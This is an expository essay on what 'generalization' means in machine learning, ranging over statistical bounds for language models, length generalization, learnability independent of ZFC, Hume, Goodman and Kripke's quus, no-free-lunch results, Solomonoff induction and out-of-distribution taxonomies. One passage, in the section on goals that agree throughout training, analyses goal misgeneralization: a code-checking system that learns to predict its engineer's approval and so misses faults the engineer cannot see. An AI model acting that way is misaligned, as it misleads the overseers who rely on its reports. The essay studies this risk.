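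Lotfi and colleagues describe the result as mathematical proof that language models can generalize beyond their training samples. This is correct in the statistical sense, but the proof covers the compressed network, which often writes ungrammatical text. On new documents, the compressed network gave the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,500. An ordinary network of the same design gave it about 1 in 20, but its bound was worse than guessing because it doesn't compress enough. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a held-out sample, gives a far tighter bound on how well a network predicts new documents. The compression bound is interesting because it uses only the training data, so it helps explain why a network fitted to old text can also predict new text.

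Later researchers obtained bounds for better models by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reports bounds that beat guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model in practical use. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the method and applies it to Pythia, a family of models with public training data.

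Finzi and colleagues measure loss in nats, where a loss of x nats means the model gave the right token a probability of e^(−x). In their worked example, the model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in 3 bits, and the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats. The model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7 on its training data, and the guarantee corresponds to about 1 in 45. Guessing would give 1 in 50,000.

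This theorem bounds something narrower than the title suggests. It keeps the text before each token exactly as it was in training and resamples only the next token. It therefore covers new continuations of training passages, and the paper acknowledges that generalization to whole new sequences still needs explaining. The claim about scale also rests partly on observation. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the two largest terms in the bound don't shrink as models grow. To argue that the bound still improves, the paper assumes that the empirical law relating loss to model size and data continues to hold.

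### When the distribution changes

All these bounds assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out what happens otherwise. For every hypothesis in a given set, they proved that

risk on the new distribution ≤ risk on the old distribution + d + λ.

Two hypotheses in the set may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other, and d is the largest such difference for any pair. Each hypothesis also has a risk under each distribution, and λ is the smallest sum of these two risks for any hypothesis in the set.

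The proof compares the learner's hypothesis with the one that achieves this smallest total. When the learner's hypothesis is wrong on a new case, either the other hypothesis is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most d higher on new cases than on old ones, and on old cases they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

An examiner can estimate d without knowing the right answers to new cases, since d depends only on where hypotheses disagree, but λ depends on those answers. Suppose the 2,000 sums are the training data and test (b), with numbers above 56, is the new distribution. If the hypothesis set contains both ordinary addition and Kripke's rule, which gives 5 for any sum with a number above 56, they agree on every old case and disagree on every new one, so d is 100 points and the bound is vacuous. If the set contains only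 ordinary addition, d is zero. Then λ is zero if the right answers in test (b) follow ordinary addition and 100 points if they follow Kripke's rule, and no one can tell which from the training data.

Even a perfect score on the training distribution leaves this question open. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that language models with the same test loss can behave very differently outside that distribution. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which obey two rules: the letters are equally frequent, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the network openings such as "abaa", which break the rule about order and never occur in the training distribution, and checked whether it would still finish with equal numbers of a's and b's. It did so 43.7% of the time. They used extra training examples to push two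 other networks towards or away from doing this. Both reached the same test loss as the original network, but their success rates were very different.

This is because the risk is an average weighted by probability, so an answer to a question with probability zero doesn't affect it. Answers to rare questions barely affect it. If one prompt in a million requires a certain skill, lacking that skill adds at most one in a million to a model's error rate, which a test with 10,000 items can't detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about learning from examples in the prompt. Using a standard mathematical model of this ability, they start with a distribution over texts that has it. For any sufficiently large number of examples, they construct another distribution, as close to the first as they like by the usual measure, that gives the wrong answer after a prompt with that many examples.

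The statistical definition remains exact despite their argument. An examiner can define a distribution over openings like "abaa", draw a sample and bound the success rate on those openings, just as for any other target cases. But low risk on ordinary text is not a substitute for that test.

### Proofs about longer inputs

An examiner can check all 810,000 sums in test (c), so a claim about them doesn't need a theorem. There are about 8 × 10^39 sums of two 20-digit numbers, so a claim about those, or about sums of numbers of every length, needs either a sample or a proof. A proof must assume something about the right answers to the new cases, since the training data don't determine them. Recent theorems about transformers assume that the right answers follow a rule that a certain kind of transformer can compute.

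Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider an idealized learner of a rule. At stage n, it sees the rule's correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. From the transformers that reproduce these outputs exactly, it picks one that is nearly as simple as possible, by a measure that includes the number of layers, the precision and the size of the weights. They prove that, from some stage on, the chosen transformer is correct for all inputs up to length n, twice the length the learner has seen. The theorem assumes that a single idealized transformer can compute the rule at every length while using position only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby symbols or following a repeating pattern. The result holds because the simplicity measure leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong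 one makes a mistake at some length, so eventually only correct ones remain.

The guarantee covers deciding which of two letters is more frequent and checking whether brackets balance, but not copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers. For any rule it covers, a person who knows the first half of an input of length 2N can tell someone else everything relevant in about C·log N bits, where C is a constant. Checking whether the second half copies the first takes far more bits. This doesn't prove that transformers can't extend addition to longer numbers. A network that encoded positions differently has gone from 40-digit to 100-digit sums.

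The theory predicted the results of actual training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 from 17 simple formal languages and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The networks succeeded on the 13 languages that the theory covers and failed on the others. But the theorem guarantees success only "from some stage on", so a network that fails at length 150 doesn't contradict it, since that stage may come later.

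Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no general method can calculate how long the training inputs have to be, even for transformers with two layers. They study C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often certain conditions have held so far in a text, and which is equivalent to one mathematical model of transformers. If a method could compute, from a limit on program size, a length by which any two different programs within the limit would have disagreed, then a computer could decide whether two programs are equivalent by trying all texts up to that length. But Yang and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some text exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. Comparing that program with one that accepts nothing would decide whether the equation has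 a solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no general method can do that. A sufficient length exists for each program size, but it grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate.

The result depends on the transformer's numerical precision growing with the length of the input. Yang and colleagues prove that when the precision is fixed, as it is on real hardware, a length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

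Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combine this with the statistical bounds. They show that a fixed-precision transformer that doesn't encode positions behaves like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. If two such transformers agree on every text up to a certain length, C, they agree on all texts. When the training texts are random, the number required depends on how likely a text is to take the machine through C changes of state. For example, if there are two letters and C is 20, the theorem requires about a million times as many training texts when they have length 20 as when they are very long, but less than twice as many when they have length 40.

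Henry and colleagues found a similar advantage for longer texts in experiments, but the guarantee is impractical for large models. With ten layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, both of their formulas for C give more than 10^40, and most language models encode positions anyway.

### A question that the axioms leave open

Computers can't calculate the lengths that Yang and colleagues studied, but mathematicians may still be able to prove things about particular programs. For one exactly defined learning problem, the standard axioms of mathematics don't determine the answer. In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a website owner choosing an advertisement. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of visitors. The owner wants the one that appeals to the largest share of future visitors, but has only a random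 sample of past visitors.

In the difficult case, the visitors are points on the line from 0 to 1, and there is an advertisement for every finite set of points. The unknown distribution puts all its probability on a list of points, which may be endless, so some finite set always captures 99% of the probability. The question is whether any learning rule can find such a set, with high probability, from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the distribution. Returning the sample itself isn't enough. If a million points are equally likely, 100 draws cover at most 0.01% of the probability.

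The preprint *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) turns this question into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob at most d of them, where d is fixed no matter how many she receives. Bob must then name a finite set that contains everything Alice received. The question is whether they can agree beforehand on a strategy that always succeeds.

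If they can, the problem is learnable. The learner applies Bob's rule to every group of up to d points in its sample and returns all the points that he would name. This works because, if we draw m + 1 points and hide one at random, the learner sees the other m, and Alice could summarize all m + 1 with at most d of them. Unless the hidden point is among those d, the learner has the whole summary, so the set it returns includes the hidden point. The learner therefore misses a new draw with probability at most d/(m + 1). Ben-David and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the problem is learnable, Alice and Bob have a strategy for some d.

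Alice needs to send only one number if she and Bob use whole numbers from 0 upwards instead of points on the line. She sends her largest number, and Bob names every whole number up to it. This method fails for points on the line because infinitely many points lie below any point except 0.

How many points Alice needs to send depends on how many points the line has. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on for the next larger infinite sizes. The continuum hypothesis says that the line has ℵ₁ points. If so, the points can be arranged in an order, different from the usual one, in which only countably many come before any given point. For each point, Alice and Bob agree on a numbered list of the points before it. Alice sends the last of her points in this order, along with whichever of her other points has the highest number on the last point's list.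 Bob names the last point and everything on its list up to and including the other point, so two points are enough.

d points are enough exactly when the line has fewer than ℵ_d points. The problem is learnable exactly when some d works, which means the line has fewer than ℵ_ω points, where ℵ_ω is the first size larger than all of ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. If the standard axioms, known as ZFC, are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute learnability. Kurt Gödel showed that they can't refute the continuum hypothesis, which would make the problem learnable. Paul Cohen's methods show that they also allow the line to have more than ℵ_ω points, which would make it unlearnable. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls such a statement "independent" and keeps "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can answer.

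An exact definition therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can prove or refute a claim that uses it. Experiments wouldn't help, because the claim here is about whether a certain mathematical function exists. Ben-David and colleagues say that this case may not arise in practice. It doesn't affect the bound for a finished learner and 1,000 test items.

A common reply is that a learner should be an algorithm. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) reports that Ben-David and colleagues themselves attributed the problem to counting any mathematical function as a learner, even those no computer could carry out. It also reports that Agarwal and colleagues began to rework the theory for computable learners in 2020. A computer can only receive points with finite descriptions, and there are no more of those than whole numbers, so Alice needs to send only one point.

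This requirement changes other results too. According to *Find a witness or shatter* (2023), there is a set of hypotheses with VC dimension at most 2 that no algorithm can learn if it must output a hypothesis from the set, although an algorithm that may output other rules can learn it easily. Finite VC dimension is therefore no longer enough for learning when the output must come from the set. In *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) show that a computable version of such a dimension determines what algorithms can learn when there are finitely many possible labels.

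Independence also arises in problems closer to ordinary PAC learning. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that see only positive examples, as in Valiant's example of a learner who sees elephants but no non-elephants. They construct a set of hypotheses with VC dimension 2 that can be learned by a learner that makes random choices. Whether a learner without random choices can learn it is independent of ZFC. The construction needs an enormous domain. For countable domains, they prove within ZFC that three conditions determine which sets of hypotheses such a learner can learn.

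*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that even when everything is restricted to algorithms and whole numbers, no program can decide, for every set of hypotheses, whether it is learnable. If the ZFC axioms settled every such question correctly, a program could find each answer by searching through all proofs from the axioms one by one. Since no such program exists, the axioms must also leave some of these questions unsettled.

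## Why every definition assumes something about which patterns count

The theorems about learning all assume something that the training data don't contain, such as a distribution shared by old and new cases or a list of hypotheses fixed in advance. Many philosophers and computer scientists think no theorem could avoid such an assumption. In their view, generalization is always relative to an assumption about which patterns count, and a precise claim about generalization must include that assumption.

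### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

The view goes back to David Hume (1711–1776), who asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic doesn't, because we can suppose without contradiction that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Experience doesn't either. Such expectations have mostly come true, but that supports the next one only if the future will resemble the past, which is what we were trying to show.

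Hume's question assumes that we know what it would mean for the future to resemble the past. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this is open too. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the word "green" to emeralds dug up after that date, we expect green stones, and if we extend "grue", we expect blue ones. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define "green". Goodman advised extending the words that people have long used to make predictions, which describes our habits well but doesn't show that they will succeed.

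In 1982 Saul Kripke posed a puzzle about rules. Someone who has never added a number above 56 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a rule that matches addition unless either number is above 56, when it gives 5. The answer should then have been 5. The person's past answers fit both rules. Replying "I meant that I would count the two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. An emerald dug up after Goodman's date will be green or blue whatever anyone calls it, but no such observation could make 125 right, because that depends on whether the question was about addition.

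A learner that studied the 2,000 sums and answers 5 to 68 + 57 has therefore continued a pattern that fits all its data. The examiner marks this as a failure only because the answer key for test (b) comes from ordinary addition. The same problem arises inside the training range, because another rule agrees with addition on the 2,000 studied sums and gives 5 for the remaining 1,249.

### Counting the functions that fit

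The no-free-lunch theorems state this mathematically. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could have any of the k answers, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Fixing the answer at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 unseen inputs free, so exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible answer there, and the data provide no reason to prefer one answer over another.

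In their example, the inputs and the answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the answer for 0. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit those three examples, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers for 0, about 15 quintillion for each.

Most people would guess that every number goes to itself. Another possible rule is to compute x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) and take the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so this rule also fits the data, but it sends 0 to 9.

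Statistical learning theory gives stronger guarantees against overfitting when a learner chooses from a smaller set of rules, but it doesn't determine which small set to use. The plainer rule is one of 361 straight lines (rules of the form ax + b) on these 19 points, compared with 130,321 rules that use powers up to x³. The rival also belongs to a set of 361, the rules that begin with x³ − 4x². Choosing that set after seeing the data is cheating, but a learner that had started with it would have the same guarantee as one that started with straight lines. Preferring low powers of x isn't a general solution either, because it works badly for "round down to the nearest ten", which is simple in a different way.

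A natural reply is that experience has taught us which kinds of pattern tend to hold. Ebtekar and colleagues answer it with the same count. Suppose the learner has already met many problems of this kind and, generously, has seen the complete function for each. There are 19^19 possible functions on 19 points. If we number them, the question "Which function belongs to problem 1, problem 2, problem 3 and so on?" is one more function to learn from examples. Among all the sequences of problems that agree with the past ones, every function comes next equally often. Past patterns are a guide to the next only if problems themselves follow a pattern, which brings back Hume's circle. (Natural selection is no exception if the first creatures compute functions chosen at random.)

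The count doesn't show that all ways of learning are equally good, although the computer scientist David Wolpert, who published the first no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s, described them that way. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain his reasoning with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each morning from the ones before. Every rule is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories and on none in one history, so on average it is right half the time.

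This average gives all eight histories the same weight. Accepting those weights means assuming that Monday's oatmeal is no evidence about Tuesday's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weights need justification as much as any others, and that Wolpert didn't provide it. They keep a weaker conclusion that needs no weights: every rule that uses only the data does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

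### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then question whether learning algorithms use only the data. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is the set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. The user has to supply the model, which contains the assumption about which patterns count, before the algorithm can run. The bias of such an algorithm is hardly hidden, because the user chooses it by choosing the model.

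We can then judge an algorithm by how well it uses the model it is given. The simplest algorithm picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. If the model contains M hypotheses and the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most √(ln M/(2n)) above that of the best hypothesis in the model. With 2,000 examples and 2^100 hypotheses, this is about 13 percentage points. If an algorithm instead picks the hypothesis with the most training errors, its expected risk is within the same bound of the worst hypothesis's risk. This is a good reason to prefer the first algorithm to the second, and it holds for every distribution.

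This guarantee doesn't extend to test (b), whose sums come from a different distribution. To support a prediction about 68 + 57, the model must leave out quus and every other rule that agrees with addition for numbers up to 56 but differs for larger ones, and the user has to defend leaving them out.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the model itself still needs a justification. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume confused the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor and an engineer can rely on different local assumptions and defend each on its own evidence. But that evidence rests on further assumptions, and repeatedly asking for reasons eventually leads back to Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and claim only that machine learning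 hasn't made the problem deeper.

### Short programs and the information at hand

Ebtekar and colleagues want one assumption that suits every problem, instead of a new model for each. They start from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, digit by digit, by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs. A program of b bits starts with a weight of 2^(−b), and programs then gain or lose weight depending on how well they predict.

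The loss on each digit, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the method gave to the digit that appeared. The average gives any sequence at least 2^(−b) times the probability that a b-bit program gives it, so the method's total loss is at most b bits more than that program's, however long the sequence is.

A program for quus needs a program for addition and a check for large numbers. If the check takes 20 bits, addition starts with about a million times the weight of quus. The two programs make the same predictions for every sum in the training range, so the data never change this ratio. The method therefore strongly favours addition's answer, 125, over the answer quus gives. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference.

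Critics reply that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with quus built in, the program for addition is longer than the one for quus because it has to cancel the exception for large numbers, just as speakers of Goodman's language need a date to define "green". Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, we can find a language that ranks them in whatever order we like, and that no language is the simplest in itself, since each is the simplest when used to describe the others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, also note that any string is simple for some choice of machine.

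Defenders usually answer that changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translation program. Enough data will outweigh that amount, but nobody knows in advance how much is enough. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the probabilities two versions of the method assign to the same sequence can differ by any factor.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the objection and cite more evidence for it. Any set of starting weights counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, and for sequences of a given length, we can find a version of Solomonoff's method with almost any preferences we want. They therefore give up on absolute simplicity and favour programs that are short given the information already at hand, which they call the information vantage point.

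An AI program with an internet connection can use a short command to fetch software libraries, public data and other trained models. A predictor that uses these can therefore count as short, even if it would be extremely long when written out in full. A predictor that contains next year's share prices doesn't count as short, because no short command can fetch those prices.

Their main theorem limits regret, which is the method's extra loss compared with some other predictor. On any data, the regret is at most the information about those data that the other predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. They also prove that a program of r bits that runs on the information at hand produces on average at most about r bits of this missing information, even if it uses random numbers. So the only way to do much better than the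 method is to have known something about the answers in advance.

The theorem guarantees that no realistic alternative will do much better than the method, but the paper acknowledges that the method may still predict badly. The theorem also limits only the total loss, not the loss on each question. If the limit is 20 bits, then the first time the method is given a number above 56, it could assign a probability of one in a million to the right answer to 68 + 57 without breaking the guarantee.

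No computer can carry out the method, for a reason that the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability (either one, if the probabilities were equal). A computer can generate this sequence, so some other program predicts it perfectly, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every digit. A method that predicts every sequence about as well as any program does therefore can't itself be a program. Ebtekar and colleagues treat their method as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They cite preliminary evidence that large neural networks come close to it, but they leave open whether such networks favour short programs in general. Sterkenburg objects that approximating the ideal requires deciding when to stop computing and make a prediction. If a program makes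 that decision, Putnam's argument applies to the result.

Ebtekar and colleagues say that the vantage point solves the problem of language for practical purposes, because it contains all the languages we know, and a short pointer is enough to switch to any of them. This explains why we expect 125, since our textbooks and software are full of addition, while quus appears mainly in discussions of Kripke. But a community whose textbooks taught quus would have a different vantage point, and by the same theorem, its members could hardly do better than to use it. An assumption about which patterns count therefore remains, but it now comes from the information that people happen to have inherited, which may be a better source for it than a bare preference for simplicity.

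### Goals that agree throughout training

The same gap between data and pattern affects what an AI system is trying to achieve. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this problem formally. Developers train a system with an objective, a function that scores its behaviour, under some range of conditions. The conditions are ambiguous between two objectives if, under every one of them, exactly the same behaviour is best for both. A system shows goal misgeneralization when two things are true:

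- Under all the training conditions, it behaves in the best way for the training objective.
- Under new conditions, it behaves in the best way for some other objective and does very badly by the training objective.

The requirement that the learner still perform well on another objective distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence. A learner that computes quus perfectly meets this requirement, but one that gives random answers to large sums is incompetent.

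Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce a system that misgeneralizes if it could end with any system that behaves optimally under the training conditions, and if those conditions do not distinguish the training objective from another that differs greatly from it elsewhere. Such a system would have behaved perfectly throughout training, so nothing in training rules it out.

Their example is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labelled without error. The system may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two behaviours give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most like help. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that the system can learn, the ambiguity disappears,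 but the only behaviour that always scores best is the unwanted one, predicting the engineer's labels.

The example also shows that the definition's result depends on which objective we choose. Suppose we take the training objective to be the engineer's approval, since that determines the system's score. On code that fools the engineer, the system that predicts labels still does what training rewarded, while the one that reports the hidden faults scores badly. Read literally, the definition then counts the honest system as a case of goal misgeneralization. To get the intended result, we have to specify that the objective was correctness, because the training data don't determine which objective is the right one.

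The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It assumes that training does not favour any of the systems that behave equally well under the training conditions, but real training has an inductive bias that could favour either goal.

### Whether a relative claim can be tested

Every claim of generalization depends on an assumption about which patterns count, and the data can't supply that assumption. A claim can be tested only if it states the assumption. For example, "This learner has continued a pattern in its data" is true of every learner that got its training cases right, because some pattern fits those cases together with whatever the learner answers next.

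A learner that answers 5 to every question in the test would refute the claim "After studying these 2,000 sums, this learner will give the ordinary sum in at least 90% of test (b)." Choosing ordinary addition as the standard settles what the claim is about, as choosing metres does for a claim about length. The choice isn't itself a prediction that could turn out wrong. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what "ordinary sum" means for numbers that nobody has ever added. The examiner can avoid that question for test (b) by printing all 6,751 answers beforehand, but a claim about all whole numbers has to rely on a shared understanding of the rule, because no printed list could cover them.

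The no-free-lunch count covers what follows from the training data alone, but an examiner can also check the learner's answers on new cases. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a random sample from test (b) whatever function the learner computes. It doesn't require nature to be uniform, because the randomness comes from the examiner's own draw. Muhlstein argues that generalization can't be measured, only expected. This is reasonable for his case, an endless sequence of observations that nobody can sample ahead of time, but it is wrong for a set of cases that an examiner can sample today. One of Hume's doubts remains, since the learner might behave differently tomorrow. The same doubt applies to thermometers and bridges, so it is no special reason to call claims about learners untestable.

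When nobody knows the right answers yet, as with next year's weather, the assumption is a claim about the world, so it can be false and people can test it. In the example with 19 points, anyone who assumes a straight line must predict that 0 goes to 0. If the next observation shows that 0 goes to 9, the assumption is refuted. If it shows that 0 goes to 0, the assumption has survived a test it could have failed, but 19^15 functions still fit the data and the next observation could refute it.

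Stating the model separately from the learning method also helps explain why a prediction failed. Suppose a learner picks the rule that best fits 2,000 random examples from a model of 2^100 rules, and that rule is wrong on 60% of new examples from the same distribution. The learner should have found a rule close to the best in the model, so the model very probably contains no accurate rule, and the user should look for another one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the method and the model are much harder to separate for a neural network. A failed test still refutes the claim about the network, but it may not show which assumption was wrong.

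## Definitions that name the kind of novelty

A failed test is easier to interpret if the claim specifies how the new cases are new. Test (b) contains 6,751 sums with at least one number above 56, and they are new in different ways. In 351 of them, such as 57 + 3, both numbers are below 60. The learner has seen a 5 in the tens place and a 7 in the units place, though never in the same number, so it only has to combine familiar digits. The other 6,400 sums contain a number from 60 to 99, and the learner has never seen a 6, 7, 8 or 9 in the tens place. A learner that can recombine digits but can't handle a digit in a new place will score about 5% on test (b). Saying that this learner fails on digits in new places describes it much better than saying that it fails above 56.

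The network of Lee and colleagues showed a similar pattern. It handled missing numbers but did much worse when a digit was missing from the units place. Several researchers propose abandoning the search for one meaning of generalization and requiring researchers to name the kind of novelty in every claim.

### Any difference in distribution

Many papers call data out-of-distribution if it comes from any distribution other than the training distribution. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes this as p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x), where p(x) is the probability of an input x. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (2021) uses "out-of-distribution learning" for all learning in which the evaluation distribution differs from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) still uses this definition,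 describing test data from "distributions which differ from the training data", such as medical images from another hospital or speech with another accent.

In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticize this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

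A test can meet this definition without including any new sums. Suppose an examiner draws questions only from the 2,000 sums the learner studied. The training distribution gives all 3,249 sums an equal chance, so the test distribution differs from it and the test counts as out-of-distribution. Yet a learner that has only memorized the studied sums gets full marks. Taken strictly, the definition even covers test (a), the usual example of an in-distribution test, because that test excludes the studied sums. It also puts tests (b), (c) and (d) in one category, although a learner can pass any of them and fail another.

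Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data instead. With the sums, they could look like this:

- **Transformed distributions.** The examiner changes each original sum in a fixed way that preserves the answer, such as writing it in words, as in test (d). With images, researchers often add blur or noise to photographs and keep the labels.
- **Related distributions.** The new sums come from a different source that resembles the old one. If the training sums came from a textbook, the test could use sums from shop receipts.
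- **Complement distributions.** The new cases come from whatever the training distribution leaves out. This could mean sums with larger numbers, but also subtractions or questions about geography.
- **Synthetic distributions.** The examiner makes up cases that nobody would meet in ordinary use, such as random strings of digits and plus signs.

The types differ in what counts as success. A learner should give the same answer to a transformed sum as to the original. A random string may have no right answer, so the best response may be to recognize that it isn't a sum. The complement is usually infinite, so someone also has to decide how likely each case in it is.

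Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for stating which shifts a study covers. Their types are still imprecise, since "related" doesn't specify how the two sources are related or how closely.

### Five questions about an experiment

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, offer a more detailed classification for natural language processing, the study of how computers process human language. For decades, researchers in this field tested generalization by randomly splitting their data into training and test sets. Then they found that models with excellent scores on random splits were relying on shortcuts. For example, models that had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another often succeeded using only the second sentence, because the contradictions people had written for the dataset often contained negative words.

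Hupkes and colleagues classify each experiment on five axes:

| Axis | Possible values | Test (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical use; comparison with humans; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness | whether it learned addition |
| Type of generalization | recombining known elements; new grammatical structures; new tasks; new languages; new domains; robustness to misleading patterns in the training data | partly recombination |
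| Type of shift | inputs change; right answers change; both change; researchers assume a shift without checking; several shifts | inputs change |
| Source of the shift | natural differences between datasets; an artificial split of natural data; one generated dataset; only generated data | only generated data |
| Location of the shift | between training and test; within later fine-tuning; between pretraining and further training; between pretraining and test; several places | between training and test |

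Pretraining is a model's first, general training, usually on a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose.

The third axis uses the statistical definition. A distribution over inputs x and answers y is the product of p(x), which determines how common each input is, and p(y|x), which determines its answer. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes. In what Hupkes and colleagues call a label shift, only p(y|x) changes. For example, the answer to 9 + 5 is 14 in training but becomes 2 if the examiner is thinking of hours on a clock. It is then unclear which answer would count as good generalization, because nothing in the question indicates that the rule has changed. The examiner can solve this by adding "on a clock" to the question, which makes it a new input with its own answer.

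Test (b) is a covariate shift only if we assume that one rule covers both ranges. The sum 72 + 15 has probability zero in training, so the training distribution doesn't define p(y|x) for it. An examiner who calls the test a covariate shift has already chosen addition over Kripke's quus.

Hupkes and colleagues used the axes to classify 619 experiments in 449 papers whose titles or abstracts mention generalization. Most experiments involved covariate shift. More than 30% of the studies were about new domains, such as a different genre of text, and only 3% were motivated by fairness. In a relatively large number, researchers claimed to test generalization without explicitly considering how the test data related to the training data. The share of these "assumed shifts" had grown over the previous few years, which Hupkes and colleagues call a move in the wrong direction.

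Assumed shifts occurred mostly when researchers tested a pretrained model directly, without further training. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the growing size of training collections, many of which aren't public. In a classic test, researchers ask children for the plural of an invented word, such as "wug". It is less convincing for a large language model, because the experimenter can't be sure the word is missing from its training text. Hupkes and colleagues suggest learning from psychologists who study adults, since those psychologists can't control their subjects' earlier experience either.

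They also mention the more provocative view that a language model trained on an enormous amount of English may meet so little new input in practice that it hardly needs the more complex kinds of generalization. They don't say whether this is true, but they ask researchers who think it applies to their own case to say so and explain why.

As Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge, their classification doesn't record the size of a shift. Moving from seven-digit sums to eight-digit sums falls in the same category as moving to hundred-digit sums. A claim about generalization therefore has to state both the kind of shift and its size.

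### New to the system or new to its developers

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. It distinguishes three degrees of generalization by how much the new situations differ from earlier ones, and also classifies generalization by whom the situations are new to.

Local generalization means handling new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing plenty of examples. Test (a) and the guarantees of statistical learning theory both concern this kind. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including in situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling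 entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought only humans and perhaps other intelligent species could do this.

He also separates system-centric generalization, to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, to situations new to both the system and its developers. Suppose a programmer writes the schoolbook method of addition into a program and then tests it on the 2,000 sums. Test (b) is new to the program but not to the programmer, so a perfect score is evidence of the programmer's knowledge. A score on test (b) can't distinguish this program from a learner that worked out the method itself.

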